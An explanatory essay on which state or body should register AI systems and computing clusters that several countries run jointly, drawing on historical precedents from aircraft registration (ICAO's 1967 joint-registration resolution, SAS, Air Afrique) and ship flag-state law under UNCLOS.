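# Who should register AI systems and computing clusters that several countries run together

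## What a register does, and why joint AI projects lack an obvious one

A register is an official list that identifies things or actors and links each to someone accountable for it. Governments keep registers of companies, ships, aircraft, medicines and chemicals, and some have recently started registers of AI systems. Usually one company files an entry with one authority, but this becomes complicated when companies and governments from several countries build or run an AI system together. The machines may be in one country, belong to a company from another and be run by engineers who work for a company from a third.

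An AI system or computing cluster that several countries run together could be registered by one of three main candidates: the host state (where the facility stands), the state of the operator (where the company that runs it has its main place of business) or an international body. Lawyers have dealt with versions of this choice for about a century, for aircraft, ships, satellites and jointly owned plants, and the answers differ from field to field. The choice is difficult partly because the word "register" covers several different jobs.

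### Five jobs, often in different hands

*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes that national governments keep registers of the most capable AI models, and it uses company registration as a basic example of what a register is for. A company that registers has to name an agent who can accept legal papers on its behalf. Lawsuits and enforcement actions begin with the delivery of those papers, so the entry gives a court someone to reach. Besides naming who must answer, a register can identify a thing, give it a nationality, support inspection and record claims on property. In aviation and shipping, no single list does all five.

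Under the United States Code's *Registration of aircraft* (2009), an American aircraft's certificate of registration settles its nationality for international purposes, and the operator must show the certificate to any federal, state or local law enforcement officer who asks. But the certificate is not evidence of who owns the aircraft if ownership is disputed. Britain's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) similarly says in *What do the data fields mean* that its aircraft register is not a register of legal ownership. In *Change of ownership*, it advises buyers to search a separate register of aircraft mortgages before they complete a purchase.

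Across borders, claims on aircraft go on another list altogether, the International Registry, which opened in March 2006. Cuming (2006), in *The International Registry for Interests in Aircraft*, stresses that even this one is "not a title registry". It ranks competing claims: if two banks have lent against the same aircraft, the bank that filed first generally comes first. A company in Dublin, Aviareto, keeps the list, and the Council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, supervises it. The two systems even disagree about what the thing is. Nationality belongs to the aircraft as a whole, whereas the property registry takes one entry for the airframe and another for each engine, so a twin-engined jet can have one nationality and three property entries. (A computing cluster full of separately financed chips would raise the same problem on a larger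 scale.)

For ships, by contrast, a private company, S&P Global, allocates identification numbers, while states handle registration. Under a scheme of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), each ship keeps its number for life, through any change of flag, name or owner. IMO (2025) gives fraud prevention as one reason for keeping the number when the flag changes. According to IMO's *Implementation of resolution A.1215(34)* (2026), however, a ship's status depends on the certificates that its flag state issues, and the scheme is not meant to affect questions of liability. Under that circular, if two or more states have registered a ship at once, its status becomes "unknown", the same label that S&P Global gives a ship when it has no information about the flag.

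Registration has more legal effect for satellites. Tăiatu and Hobe's *Registration of Space Objects* describes it as the way a state continues to apply its law to an object that has left its territory, since the law of the country of registration applies on board a ship, aircraft or spacecraft. A UN office keeps the international list, which helps identify the states that bear responsibility and liability, but the office doesn't take on that responsibility itself.

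A private firm can therefore issue the number, a state can confer the nationality, and another company can rank the creditors. Someone who proposes "a register" for a joint AI system could mean one that does any of these things.

### Who keeps the list, and who has to file

The registrar is the state or body that keeps the register, and the registrant is whoever must file the entry. Choosing them is two separate decisions, but "Country C should register the system" could refer to either one. It could mean that C's government keeps the entry, or that a company from C must file one, possibly with another government.

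The owner of an American aircraft applies to register it, and the Federal Aviation Administration keeps the register. Under the British rules on *Registration and marking* (2018), the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) may instead register an aircraft in the name of a qualified person who charters it "by demise", meaning under a lease that hands over possession and control. It may do so even if an unqualified person has an interest in the aircraft as owner. When a group owns an aircraft, the CAA registers it in the name of a trustee, who must tell the CAA when a new member joins. These groups are typically a few people sharing a light aircraft, but registering several owners under one name is the closest ordinary registration practice comes to a consortium.

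States register satellites with the UN, but the registrants for AI have mostly been companies. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes an EU rule that requires the provider of a system on the law's high-risk list to register itself and the system in an EU database before the system goes on the market. McKernon and colleagues likewise propose that developers file with registers kept by national governments, with fines for noncompliance set as a share of annual turnover. They would also require businesses that use a frontier model to check that it is registered, which would put commercial as well as legal pressure on the developer.

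They considered two ways to save a developer that works in several countries from filing the same form many times. One country could recognise an entry in another's register, or several countries could eventually share one. Neither settles which member of a consortium is "the developer".

### Chips, clusters, runs, weights and services

The designers of a register must also choose what each entry describes. At least five things in an AI project could be registered, and they don't all stay in one place.

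Chips are the closest parallel to aircraft engines. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) discuss an international chip registry in which makers, sellers and resellers would report each transfer to a ledger that auditors could check for smuggling. Every chip would carry a unique physical identifier, though they say it is an open question how to add one cheaply without damaging the chip. The ledger would show who holds how much compute, the processing capacity used to train or run AI, but not what they do with it.

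A training cluster is a set of chips networked to train a model together. Sastry and colleagues use "cluster" for any amount of compute that works as a single system, even if its parts are far apart. In practice the parts are usually in one large data centre, because communicating over long distances reduces efficiency. But under their definition a single cluster could cross a border and so have two host states.

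A training run is an event rather than an object. It uses a measurable number of computing operations and produces a model. To know about a run beforehand, a registrar needs a plan from the developer. A registrar who learns of it afterwards has only records to inspect, and the cluster may already be running someone else's job.

The training run produces numbers called model weights. Anyone with a copy of them can run the model, and copies are easy to make. McKernon and colleagues propose a register that mainly covers models at this level, recording their size, training data, compute, architecture and test results. They would let developers group related models into families so that each small revision doesn't need its own entry.

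The deployed service or agent comes last, and it is what people deal with directly. *Law at the Speed of AI* reports a proposal by Werbach for registering AI agents in tiers. The basic tier gives an agent a unique identifier. The standard tier adds its function, the deployer responsible for it, the data it may access and how autonomously it works. In return, the deployer gets legal protections.

China already registers algorithmic services and large models on separate tracks. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (2026) describes the first track as concerned with effects on behaviour and society, and the second with technical capability. The registry held 5,822 entries from 3,787 entities in November 2025. It is still unclear, however, exactly what counts as an AI system. *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (2026) points out that the European Commission's guidelines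 exclude logistic regression from the definition but include expert systems, while conceding that no exhaustive list is possible.

### Two ways to claim authority

To keep a useful register, a state needs authority over whoever has to file. International lawyers call this authority jurisdiction. *Jurisdiction in Cyberspace* (van Benthem, Kulesza and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the power to make binding rules (prescriptive jurisdiction) from the power to make people obey them (enforcement jurisdiction). This distinction goes back to the *Lotus* case of 1927, which arose from a collision between a French and a Turkish ship. The Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state has wide freedom to apply its laws to acts abroad, but may not exercise its power on another state's territory without a rule that permits it.

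The second half of that ruling still stands, but the first half no longer holds up as well. Van Benthem and colleagues conclude from what states now do that a state needs some recognised link to the person, object or conduct it wants to regulate.

Territory is the most basic link. A state makes law for what happens within its borders, and a teaching module from the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) explains that this sovereignty extends to computing infrastructure. The other main link is nationality, which lets a state apply its law to its people and companies abroad. Ryngaert, in *International jurisdiction law*, notes that states use nationality especially in economic law, for instance to make locally incorporated firms check for human rights problems in their overseas operations. The United Nations' *Extraterritorial jurisdiction* (2014) lists the spread of multinational corporations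 among the reasons for the growth of jurisdiction beyond a state's borders. States can also base jurisdiction on the nationality of a victim, threats to their security or the universal condemnation of certain crimes, but these matter less for deciding who registers a data centre.

The law of jurisdiction has no formal ranking of these links. If one state has the data centre and another has the company, both may make rules for the same activity, and neither state's rules automatically prevail. Ryngaert notes that in criminal cases, the state where the crime happened often goes first in practice, because it's more likely to have the suspect in custody. A state with a data centre on its soil has a similar advantage of possession.

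Ryngaert doubts that a state can claim jurisdiction based on a fleeting connection to its territory, such as an email that happened to pass through a server there. Van Benthem and colleagues add that cloud providers can split one job across servers in several states, which makes the place of processing hard to identify, and that the state with the server may have little stake in the conduct. These objections matter for a chatbot that answers queries from whichever data centre is free. They are much weaker for a large training cluster, which Sastry and colleagues describe as thousands of specialised chips in a building that draws a great deal of power. Such a cluster is easy to locate, and the state that supplies its electricity presumably has a stake in how it is used.

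### One model and four states

Suppose states A, B and C fund an AI model. The computing cluster is in A. A company from B owns it, and a company from C operates it. After training, copies of the model's weights serve users in a fourth state, D, which provided no funding.

Each of the four has a reasonable claim to make rules. A's claim rests on territory, B's on the owner's nationality, C's on the operator's nationality and D's on its market. Ryngaert describes how the EU and the United States use access to their consumers as a territorial basis for regulating business done elsewhere, and the EU's data protection law is the best-known case. These claims do not establish what each of the four could learn and enforce as registrar.

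A can send inspectors into the building to count the chips, meter the power and, if necessary, cut the power off. But it can't easily tell what the machines are computing. Sastry and colleagues explain that a chip receives only very low-level instructions, from which it is hard to tell the purpose of a job. Some clues are available from outside. A cluster that serves customers needs constant internet traffic, while one that trains a model typically reads data stored on site. So A might learn that a training run is under way without learning much about the model. A can demand more information from the operator's staff and offices on its territory, but its inspectors can't reach files that exist only at headquarters in C.

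B has authority over the company that owns the cluster. It can require the company to report what it bought, whom it leased the cluster to and on what terms, and can punish it at home for refusing. If the lease allows the owner to end it, B could order the owner to do so. Whether the owner knows what its tenant is training depends on the contract, and an owner that only collects rent may know less than the electricity supplier in A.

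C can probably learn the most about the work itself. Its company knows at least how much compute each customer uses, because data centre operators commonly bill by the chip-hour. If the company also runs the training, it has the logs, the test results and the weights. C can order the company to file all of this and fine it if it doesn't. But C's officials can't enter the data hall, which is in A, unless A agrees.

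D has access to the finished service. It can test the model as any user could, require the provider to join D's own register before selling there, and exclude a provider that refuses. D learns about the cluster or the training run only because someone wants to sell there, and a provider that doesn't much need D's customers can stay away.

An international registrar would start with no territory and no nationals. It would see only what states or companies filed, and could compel only what a treaty allowed. The treaty on registering space objects is a discouraging example, since Hobe observes that it spells out no consequences for a state that fails to file. The registrar would also have to be based in some country, and could be subject to that country's laws. Aviareto's *Frequently Asked Questions* explain that the firm, as a private company, must comply with sanctions, and that it has blocked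 many accounts since Russia's war in Ukraine began, although Russia is a party to the convention behind the registry. A, B and C might instead set up a common register and pool A's inspections, B's ownership records and C's access to the operator, but they would first have to settle who acts when they disagree.

Such a disagreement could arise if C's registrar disliked the operator's test results and ordered the training to stop. The operator would probably obey, since its head office is in C. If it didn't, C would need A to switch off the machines. A helped to pay for the model and may want it finished, and it has no general duty to comply. If the order came after the weights had been distributed, switching off the cluster wouldn't stop the copies that serve users in D.

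## Aircraft, 1919 to 1989: from one state's register to joint registration

For more than a century, international air law has made one state responsible for each aircraft. The Paris Convention of 1919 and the Chicago Convention of 1944, which replaced it, both give an aircraft the nationality of the state that registers it. This rule suited airlines with one home country better than those that several governments owned together, and ICAO took from 1948 to 1967 to agree on terms for sharing a register.

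### One aircraft, one state

Lawyers borrowed the idea of giving aircraft a nationality from shipping. Goreish, in *The Problem of Registration and Nationality of Aircraft*, a 1970 McGill University thesis, credits the jurist Fauchille with first proposing it in 1901. Supporters wanted each aircraft to have a state that would control its conduct and protect it abroad, and they wanted other states to be able to tell which aircraft they had agreed to let in. Sirag-Eldin (1977), in *Aircraft*, counts about thirty-eight states that joined the Paris Convention, the first treaty to adopt aircraft nationality.

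The Paris Convention originally let a state register an aircraft only if it belonged wholly to that state's nationals. If the owner was a company, its chairman and at least two-thirds of its directors had to be nationals too. A later revision dropped this ownership test, and the Chicago Convention doesn't have one.

The core Chicago rules are in Articles 17 to 21. Article 17 gives an aircraft the nationality of the state that registers it. Under Article 18, an aircraft can't have valid registrations in two states at once, although its owner can move it from one register to another. Under Article 19, each state sets its own registration rules by law, so it may accept foreign-owned aircraft. Many states chose not to, and Goreish lists Canada, the United States, Britain, France and West Germany among those whose laws still required a national link. Article 20 requires the aircraft to display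 its nationality and registration marks, and Article 21 requires a state to tell other states or ICAO, on request, who owns the aircraft on its register.

Much of the rest of the Convention depends on these five articles, because it assigns duties to "the state of registry". That state issues the aircraft's certificates of registration and airworthiness, licenses its radio, and either licenses its crew or validates licences issued by another state. Other states must accept the airworthiness certificates and crew licences if the standards behind them meet ICAO's minimum. Under Article 12, the state of registry must ensure that its aircraft follow the rules of the air wherever they fly and that anyone who breaks them is prosecuted. If one of its aircraft crashes abroad, it may send observers to the inquiry, and the state holding the inquiry must send it the report.

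Registration also brings privileges. An aircraft registered in a member state may make certain flights into other member states without a special agreement. It gets equal treatment under rules on prohibited areas and pays equal airport charges, and the states it visits can't seize it over certain patent claims. On a literal reading, an aircraft with no state of registry would have none of these privileges, and no state would owe the duties that come with registration.

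### The plan for a world airline

At the Chicago conference in late 1944, Australia and New Zealand proposed a world authority that would own the aircraft on the main international routes and run the services itself, while each country kept its domestic flights. They argued that unregulated competition in the air would lead to misunderstanding and rivalry between nations. Britain and Canada also wanted an international authority, but one that would share out routes and own no aircraft. The United States wanted only a technical and safety body.

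Brazil moved an amendment stating that the plan for a world airline lacked the necessary unanimity. The head of its delegation went further and said that "the ownership of aircraft must continue to be national". The head of the American delegation spoke of a sense of tragedy in opposing the plan, but he doubted that an untried organisation could efficiently manage the interests of so many people. The conference passed Brazil's amendment, which ended the plan.

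A smaller version of the idea survived in Article 77, which came from a Canadian draft. It lets two or more states set up "joint air transport operating organizations or international operating agencies" and makes these subject to the whole Convention, including the rules on nationality. Under its last sentence, the ICAO Council, the organisation's governing body of elected states, "shall determine in what manner" the nationality provisions apply to aircraft that international operating agencies operate. The drafters didn't define these agencies or say whether their aircraft could stay off every national register.

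Lawyers disagreed about that for two decades. Jack Richardson, a law professor whom Goreish quotes at length, held that the Convention provides only for national registration. He argued that Article 77 subjects joint airlines to all of the Convention, so the Council could decide how the nationality rules applied to them but not whether those rules applied. If the Council allowed any other kind of registration, duties that had been based on the treaty would be based only on a Council decision. Goreish replied that when a state registers a joint airline's aircraft in the ordinary way, every provision already works and the Council has nothing to determine. He concluded that the last sentence of Article 77 has a purpose only if the drafters expected some aircraft to be on a register that was not national.

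Goreish has the stronger argument on the wording, because lawyers try not to read a treaty in a way that leaves a sentence with no effect. But that argument shows only that the drafters foresaw a difficulty, not that they had a solution in mind.

### Three joint airlines on national registers

In the meantime, states were running airlines together and found ways to comply with the existing rule. The national airlines of Sweden, Denmark and Norway first pooled their intercontinental services in 1946, and an agreement that took effect in October 1950 merged their operations into the Scandinavian Airlines System (SAS). SAS was a consortium and had no charter giving it legal personality. Its three parent companies split the capital 3:2:2 and registered each type of aircraft in about the same proportion, with three-sevenths of the fleet on the Swedish register and two-sevenths each on the Danish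 and Norwegian ones.

Norwegian law allowed only Norwegian nationals to own aircraft on the Norwegian register, but five-sevenths of SAS was Swedish or Danish. So the parties agreed that each parent company would keep legal title to the aircraft registered in its name. Among themselves, they would treat the whole fleet as the consortium's property, and the consortium could lease or sell any of it.

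Crews also needed licences that were valid on all three states' aircraft. A Danish pilot with a Danish licence might fly a Swedish aircraft in the morning and a Norwegian one in the afternoon. The Swedish and Norwegian authorities therefore issued an extra document, the "insertion card", which made the Danish licence valid on their own aircraft. They did much the same for radio operators. Read strictly, the Convention required the state of registry to issue those licences itself, and Goreish concedes that the practice needs a generous reading of the text. These arrangements let staff work on the whole fleet while each of the three states was fully responsible for its own part.

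East African Airways registered a third of each type of aircraft in each of Kenya, Uganda and Tanzania. This division resembled the Scandinavian method, but the three countries had gone much further in merging the administration of their registers. Under regulations of 1965, a single East African director of civil aviation kept a separate register for each country and decided from the application which one an aircraft belonged on. One safety law covered the whole fleet, and airworthiness certificates and crew licences made no apparent distinction between the countries. From December 1967 the airline and its regulator both operated under a treaty among the three states, and a joint legislature could change the safety rules.

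Eleven African states created Air Afrique by a treaty signed at Yaoundé in March 1961, and Togo joined later. The treaty deemed the company to have the nationality of every member. It required the airline's aircraft to be jointly registered if possible. Otherwise, the members would agree on how to divide them among their national registers. ICAO had not yet said whether joint registration was possible. In practice, all the aircraft went on the Ivory Coast's register.

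Senegal's representative at ICAO told Goreish that policy considerations had led Air Afrique to seek a register outside the national system. Goreish also cites an earlier McGill thesis for the explanation that national registration did not suit some members of such airlines because they had too little money, equipment and staff. This is plausible, since a state that registers a jet has to be able to certify that it is safe, though a joint register would still have needed inspectors.

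### What the Arab League wanted

In December 1959 and January 1960, the League of Arab States asked the ICAO Council to use its power under Article 77 for an arrangement that none of these three airlines had tried. The League was planning a Pan-Arab airline with thirteen expected founders, and either the airline's head office or the League itself would keep the aircraft register. It asked what obligations the members would owe to the countries where the aircraft landed, and implicitly asked the Council to decide which "international" marks the aircraft should carry.

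Goreish gives no reason specific to this airline and suggests only that such groups generally wanted to emphasise their international character. There may also have been a practical reason, since dividing each type of aircraft among three registers is manageable, but dividing it among thirteen would have been awkward for any fleet of ordinary size. The airline was also open to Arab countries outside ICAO. Saudi Arabia, for instance, didn't join the Chicago Convention until February 1962, and an aircraft on its register before then would have had no rights under the Convention.

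The Council had reasons to be cautious. ICAO's Assembly had first asked it about international registration in 1948, and it had referred the question to a committee on air transport, which did not consider it urgent. When the committee reported in 1956, there were only two multinational airlines, SAS and Tasman Empire Airways, and both used national registers. The committee concluded that international registration would serve no practical purpose.

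When the Arab League's request arrived, the Council appointed a panel of experts, which met for a week in June 1960. Most of the panel thought that the aircraft could lawfully be registered only in a member state. They reasoned that if an agency or an international organisation kept the register, its promises would replace those of a sovereign state, and that if the states kept a joint register, the aircraft would have no nationality.

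The Council was unwilling to endorse these conclusions and merely passed them on. It told the League that the Scandinavian precedent would meet its needs, and that the aircraft could carry the League's emblem next to a national mark. Its main argument was that some of the airline's members might be outside the Convention. Goreish regards this as an attempt to get around the problem rather than solve it.

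### How ICAO's lawyers changed their minds

The Tokyo Convention of 1963, which deals with offences on board aircraft, helped to shift opinion. It relies on the state of registration to take jurisdiction over those offences. Delegates from Congo (Brazzaville) and Senegal, both members of Air Afrique, pointed out that the airline's aircraft might one day have no such state. The conference responded with Article 18, which requires states that jointly operate aircraft "not registered in any one state" to choose one of themselves to be treated as the state of registration. The negotiators had now accepted in a treaty that such aircraft could exist, though this did not settle how to read the Chicago Convention.

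In 1964 Air Afrique's member states, through their economic union, and the United Arab Republic (then Egypt's name) asked ICAO to look at the question again. A legal sub-committee met in 1965 and 1967 and went through the Convention article by article. It found that Article 17 determines an aircraft's nationality if a state registers it, but doesn't require that a state do so. It considered joint registration different from the multiple registrations that Article 18 forbids, because several states would together make a single registration.

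Britain's representative, Salmon, raised a constitutional objection. The Council could act by a bare majority of 14 states, and he doubted that the Convention was meant to let 14 states impose such a change on 96 others. He added that if some of those others refused to recognise the aircraft, the dispute might set back practical cooperation. The majority answered that Article 77 required the Council to make a determination, so the Council must have the power to make one. They added that the Council already made rules for flight over the high seas that bound every member. Congo's representative pointed out that the Convention requires special majorities for some decisions but not for this one.

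These answers address the Council's legal power better than Salmon's practical worry. The sub-committee seems to have recognised this, since the plan it recommended included guarantees for outside states. ICAO's full Legal Committee unanimously approved the substance of the plan in September 1967.

### The resolution of 14 December 1967

The 26 Council representatives present adopted the resolution unanimously. The Council held that the Convention could apply, without amendment, to aircraft that were not on a national register, as long as their owners' governments met certain basic criteria. All ICAO member states would then have to treat these aircraft like any others.

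The resolution allows two systems. In joint registration, the states that own an airline set up a register separate from their national ones. One state may keep the whole register, or different states may keep different parts of it. Either way, an aircraft appears on it only once. In international registration, an international organisation with its own legal personality keeps the register, whether or not its members are the states that own the airline. The sub-committee had thought that even ICAO could do this, although it would need at least its Assembly's approval.

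The United Nations had already used aircraft without a nationality, one in Korea in 1954 and several in the Congo between 1960 and 1963. They carried UN markings and had no national registration. But the UN's lawyers attributed the Korean case to an emergency and did not treat it as a precedent. The UN also was not a party to the Chicago Convention and did not run air services.

The first criterion for joint registration is that the states behind the airline are "jointly and severally" bound by all the duties of a state of registry. In ordinary legal usage, this means an outside government can hold any one of them responsible for the whole of a duty, even one that owns only a twelfth of the airline. Goreish calls this condition indispensable because governments could otherwise use a shared register to escape their obligations.

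Second, the members must choose one member state for each aircraft to receive and answer complaints from other governments. This choice is for convenience and doesn't change the other members' liability. Goreish noticed that the resolution doesn't explain how a foreign government would find out which state had been chosen, so a complaint might go to the wrong one. The model scheme attached to the resolution reduces this problem by having every member accept complaints.

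Under a note to this criterion, the daily work falls to the state that keeps the register, or the part of it that lists the aircraft. On behalf of all the members, this state issues the registration certificate, certifies the aircraft as airworthy and licenses the crew. The resolution doesn't require the same state to handle complaints, although that would be the obvious arrangement.

The third criterion forbids discrimination against the aircraft of other countries. The Council was thinking particularly of cabotage, the right of a state to reserve flights between two points on its own territory for its own airlines. If Kenya, Uganda and Tanzania had put their aircraft on a joint register, they might have claimed that a flight from Nairobi to Kampala was domestic and shut foreign airlines out of it. Some governments had at first opposed joint registration because they feared this. Under the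 resolution, sharing a register does not merge the members' territories for cabotage or change the rules on prohibited areas or airport charges.

Fourth, the members must ensure that their laws and procedures for the shared airline meet ICAO's requirements "in a uniform manner". If each departed from ICAO's standards in its own way, they would be jointly liable for duties that differed between members. Gerald FitzGerald, an air lawyer who wrote about the plan in 1967, expected trouble where one member was more technically advanced than the others and had stricter rules. He thought the group would probably give the leading role to the state with the highest standards. East African Airways would have had no difficulty with uniformity, since its three states already shared a safety law.

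For international registration, the Council kept the criteria on liability, discrimination and uniform rules, but replaced the one on naming a state for each aircraft. Instead, the organisation's members must satisfy the Council that their system gives other countries "sufficient guarantees", and the Council may add further conditions. The Council had a detailed scheme for joint registration to consider, but nothing comparable for international registration.

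The resolution explains how the Convention's language about nationality applies to these aircraft. All of an airline's aircraft on the shared register carry a common mark, and they may not carry the nationality mark of any one state. Italy's representative asked whether an aircraft might display both. Australia's representative replied that making the common mark optional would be very dangerous, and Lebanon, France and Congo supported him. Outsiders had worried that the members' solidarity would be more apparent than real, and the common mark was supposed to show that all the members had accepted responsibility.

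Each aircraft is also deemed, for the purposes of the Convention, to have the nationality of every member state. FitzGerald considered this a concession to tradition that gives the aircraft a "multiple constructive nationality" when in fact it has none. Goreish largely agrees that the aircraft has no nationality in the usual sense, and sees the clause as a way to apply provisions written for national aircraft to it. This is useful because a government asking whether an aircraft "of a contracting state" has a right to fly in doesn't need to consider which contracting state.

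The fiction of several nationalities wouldn't work for Articles 25 and 26, which require a single state. Article 25 allows the authorities of the state of registry to help an aircraft in distress, and Article 26 allows that state to send observers to an accident inquiry. If an aircraft with twelve deemed nationalities crashed, twelve governments might claim the right to send observers. The resolution treats the state that keeps the register, or the relevant part of it, as the state of registry for both articles. Britain's representative asked what would happen under international registration, which has no such state. The director of ICAO's Legal Bureau answered that the organisation could perform these functions itself or designate a state to do so.

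Finally, the resolution applies only while all the states behind the airline are parties to the Chicago Convention. The Pan-Arab airline's plan to admit any Arab country would have failed this test unless every country that joined was a party. The resolution does not affect nationally registered aircraft, even if a joint airline flies them, so SAS and the others could carry on as before.

The resolution doesn't specify who should be registered as the owner. R. H. Mankiewicz, another air-law professor, thought this was for the member states to decide, while Goreish preferred the airline itself if it had its own legal personality. The resolution also sets out no procedure for disputes among the members. The state that keeps the register acts on behalf of all of them, but the resolution gives the others no vote or veto over its decisions, such as grounding an aircraft. The members would have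 to write such rules into their own agreement.

### Did the Council have to approve each plan?

The resolution requires states to bring each plan for joint or international registration to the Council, which applies the criteria to it. Mankiewicz and Goreish disagreed mainly about whether the Council had the power to insist on this.

Mankiewicz had argued in 1965 that the Council couldn't make its determination in the abstract, because there were several ways to register an aircraft outside the national system and several ways to make sure that someone carried out the duties of a state of registry. He thought the Council could judge only a definite plan, and that states should have to submit a full explanation of how they would meet their obligations.

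Goreish thought that this turned the Council into a licensing authority, a role the Convention had never given it. In his reading, Article 77 requires the Council to make one general set of rules. Those rules then become part of the Convention, and states should apply them to their own aircraft as they apply the rest of it. If a group of states later found a better method that the rules didn't cover, the Council could amend them. Some members of the Legal Committee had made the same objection, and Goreish could also quote the director of the Legal Bureau, who had told the Council that the Convention did not give it "a policeman's rôle".

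The Council adopted the committee's compromise. If a plan follows the model scheme for joint registration, approval should "merely be formal" and could be automatic. Other joint schemes, and all cases of international registration, may need a different approach.

So the text supports Mankiewicz in form, though under the model scheme Goreish gets most of what he wanted in practice. His case is weaker for international registration. The Council had not seen a plan that explained who would inspect the aircraft or discipline the crews, and it is hard to see how it could have written adequate general rules for such a plan. His remedy, an amendment whenever someone devised a new method, would also have made those states return to the Council and wait for its decision. The two men differed more over the standard joint register, where Goreish would have let states go ahead and left any objectors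 to complain afterwards. The Convention already has a procedure for such complaints. According to the director of the Legal Bureau, a state unhappy with a determination could use the dispute procedure in Article 84 and eventually appeal to the International Court of Justice.

### One entry on the list

ICAO still had to provide the marks. In January 1969 its Council amended Annex 7, its standards for marking aircraft, and the change became applicable that September. The amendment introduced the term "common mark registering authority" for whoever keeps a shared register or part of one. ICAO assigns each airline its own common mark from a series of radio call signs that the International Telecommunication Union reserves for ICAO.

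ICAO now has the series 4YA to 4YZ for common marks, and its current list of them has one entry, 4YB, for Arab Air Cargo, an airline that Jordan and Iraq set up together. Jordan performs the functions of the state of registry. The list has no mark for Air Afrique, a Pan-Arab passenger airline or any organisation that might have tried international registration. It doesn't include dates, withdrawn marks or an explanation for the absence of 4YA, so ICAO could have assigned other marks that are no longer in use.

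This is a small result for almost twenty years of work, and the terms of the resolution suggest why. In its 1960 reply to the Arab League, the Council explained that under national registration, only the state that registers an aircraft has duties for it under the Chicago Convention. On a joint register, every member is liable for every aircraft. An Air Afrique member with no aircraft on its own register could leave these duties to the Ivory Coast, but it would have become liable for the entire fleet if the airline had moved to a joint register.

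In exchange, the members would have saved little work, because under the resolution the state that keeps the register still has to inspect the aircraft and license the crews. Jordan does roughly the same for Arab Air Cargo as the Ivory Coast did for Air Afrique. The main differences are that the aircraft carry a different mark and Iraq shares the liability. Goreish found in November 1969, two months after the new marks became available, that Air Afrique's aircraft were still on the Ivorian register. Two months is too short a time to treat this as a refusal, but the airline had already flown for years without a joint register, so it no longer had its most pressing reason to change.

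A common mark didn't bring any new routes either. Scheduled airlines need traffic rights, which governments negotiate country by country, and the president of the Council agreed in 1967 that these talks would still be between two states. Governments had already found ways to accommodate joint airlines in these talks. The Scandinavian governments had a standard clause that let one of them negotiate for the whole consortium. In 1964, France accepted that the East African countries could jointly control the airline Kenya chose, and Mali accepted Air Afrique as Niger's carrier.

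There were also few candidates for joint registration. By the time the Council voted, the governments behind Central African Airways, one of a handful of multinational airlines, had decided to dissolve it. Most airlines that wanted to save money together could do so without merging. Sirag-Eldin describes how rising costs drove them to share ground handling, pool services, and lease or exchange aircraft. Only the leases and exchanges caused serious trouble with the rules on nationality. A joint register did little to help with those, because the typical problem was an aircraft registered in one country and operated by an airline from another. ICAO eventually dealt with that problem separately, through an amendment known as Article 83 *bis*.

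Of these explanations, liability and the lack of any saving in work probably matter most, because they would have put off even states that were keen on the idea. The shortage of multinational airlines explains why there were never dozens of common marks, but not why the airlines that did exist, including one whose founding treaty had called for joint registration, are missing from the list.

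## Ships and leased aircraft, 1958 to 2006: when the operator is not in the registering state

In the 1970s, aviation lawyers still treated an aircraft registered in one country and operated from another as an awkward exception, but in shipping this separation was already common. *From ‘Flags of Convenience’ to ‘Flags of Deceit’* (Cavalcanti de Mello Filho, 2025) describes how shipowners after the Second World War turned to the registers of Panama, Liberia and Honduras, which offered lower taxes and lighter rules. Trade unions objected that these states couldn't control ships whose owners were elsewhere.

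Governments tried to tie ships more closely to the states that register them, and mostly failed. For aircraft, they accepted that the operator may be in a different state and wrote a procedure for transferring duties from the registering state to the operator's state.

### One flag and a long list of duties

The modern rules for ships date from the Convention on the High Seas of 1958, and most states now follow its successor, the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea of 1982 (UNCLOS). Article 91 of UNCLOS, in the United Nations' *Part VII High Seas*, lets each state set its own conditions for registration and gives a ship the nationality of the state whose flag it may fly. It also requires "a genuine link" between the ship and the state but does not define the term.

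Article 92 requires a ship to sail under the flag of only one state. On the high seas, that state has exclusive jurisdiction over the ship, apart from exceptions in treaties. A ship that switches between two flags for convenience can't claim either nationality, and other states may treat it as stateless.

Article 94 requires the flag state, in return, to keep a register and exercise effective control over its ships "in administrative, technical and social matters". A qualified surveyor must inspect each ship before registration and at intervals afterwards. The flag state must also ensure that the officers are competent, regulate working conditions on board, follow generally accepted international standards, and hold an inquiry into serious accidents on the high seas. A state of registry has similar duties under the Chicago Convention. Both treaties place these duties on the registering state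 even if the company that runs the ship or aircraft is based in another country.

One exception in UNCLOS, Article 109 on pirate radio, seems closer to AI services than to shipping. It covers unauthorised broadcasts to the public from the high seas, and allows prosecution by the flag state, the state of registry of the installation, the broadcaster's own state, any state where people can receive the signal and any state whose authorised radio suffers interference. The negotiators evidently thought one flag state was not enough for a service that reached audiences in many countries. The same reasoning would support a claim by state D, where people use the joint model but the government had no part in building it.

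### What the genuine link is for

The phrase came from the International Law Commission, the UN body of jurists that drafts treaties. Its 1956 draft required a genuine link "for purposes of recognition" of a ship's nationality by other states. One common suggestion was that nationals of the flag state should own most of the ship, but registration practice varied so much that the commission left the term undefined. The 1958 conference deleted the words about recognition on a proposal from El Salvador, which thought they infringed sovereignty. Cavalcanti de Mello Filho notes that no other delegation commented on the provision in the final debate.

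ITLOS's *Navire « SAIGA » (No. 2)* (1999), the French text of a judgment by the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, describes a tanker with ties to several countries. A company in Cyprus owned the *Saiga*, one in Glasgow managed it and one in Geneva chartered it. Its master and crew were Ukrainian, and it flew the flag of Saint Vincent and the Grenadines. The ship sold fuel to fishing boats off West Africa until Guinean patrol boats seized it in October 1997. Guinea unloaded the cargo and convicted the master, and Saint Vincent brought a claim on the ship's behalf.

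Guinea argued that a state can't fulfil its duties for a ship unless it has jurisdiction over the owner or operator. Saint Vincent had no such jurisdiction, so Guinea claimed that there was no genuine link and that it did not have to recognise the ship's nationality. Saint Vincent replied that a local company represented the owner and that reputable classification societies (private bodies that inspect ships) surveyed the vessel at least once a year. It added that its law gave preference to Vincentian crew, although this evidently had little effect on who crewed the *Saiga*.

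ITLOS rejected Guinea's objection in *M/V "SAIGA" (No. 2)* (1999). It concluded that the genuine link requirement is meant to make flag states carry out their duties more effectively, not to give other states criteria for challenging a registration. A state that has clear grounds to think a ship is not under proper control may report this to the flag state, which must then investigate. The tribunal also found that Guinea had not proved the absence of a link. IMO's *Registration of ships and fraudulent registration matters* now describes the requirement's purpose in nearly the same words.

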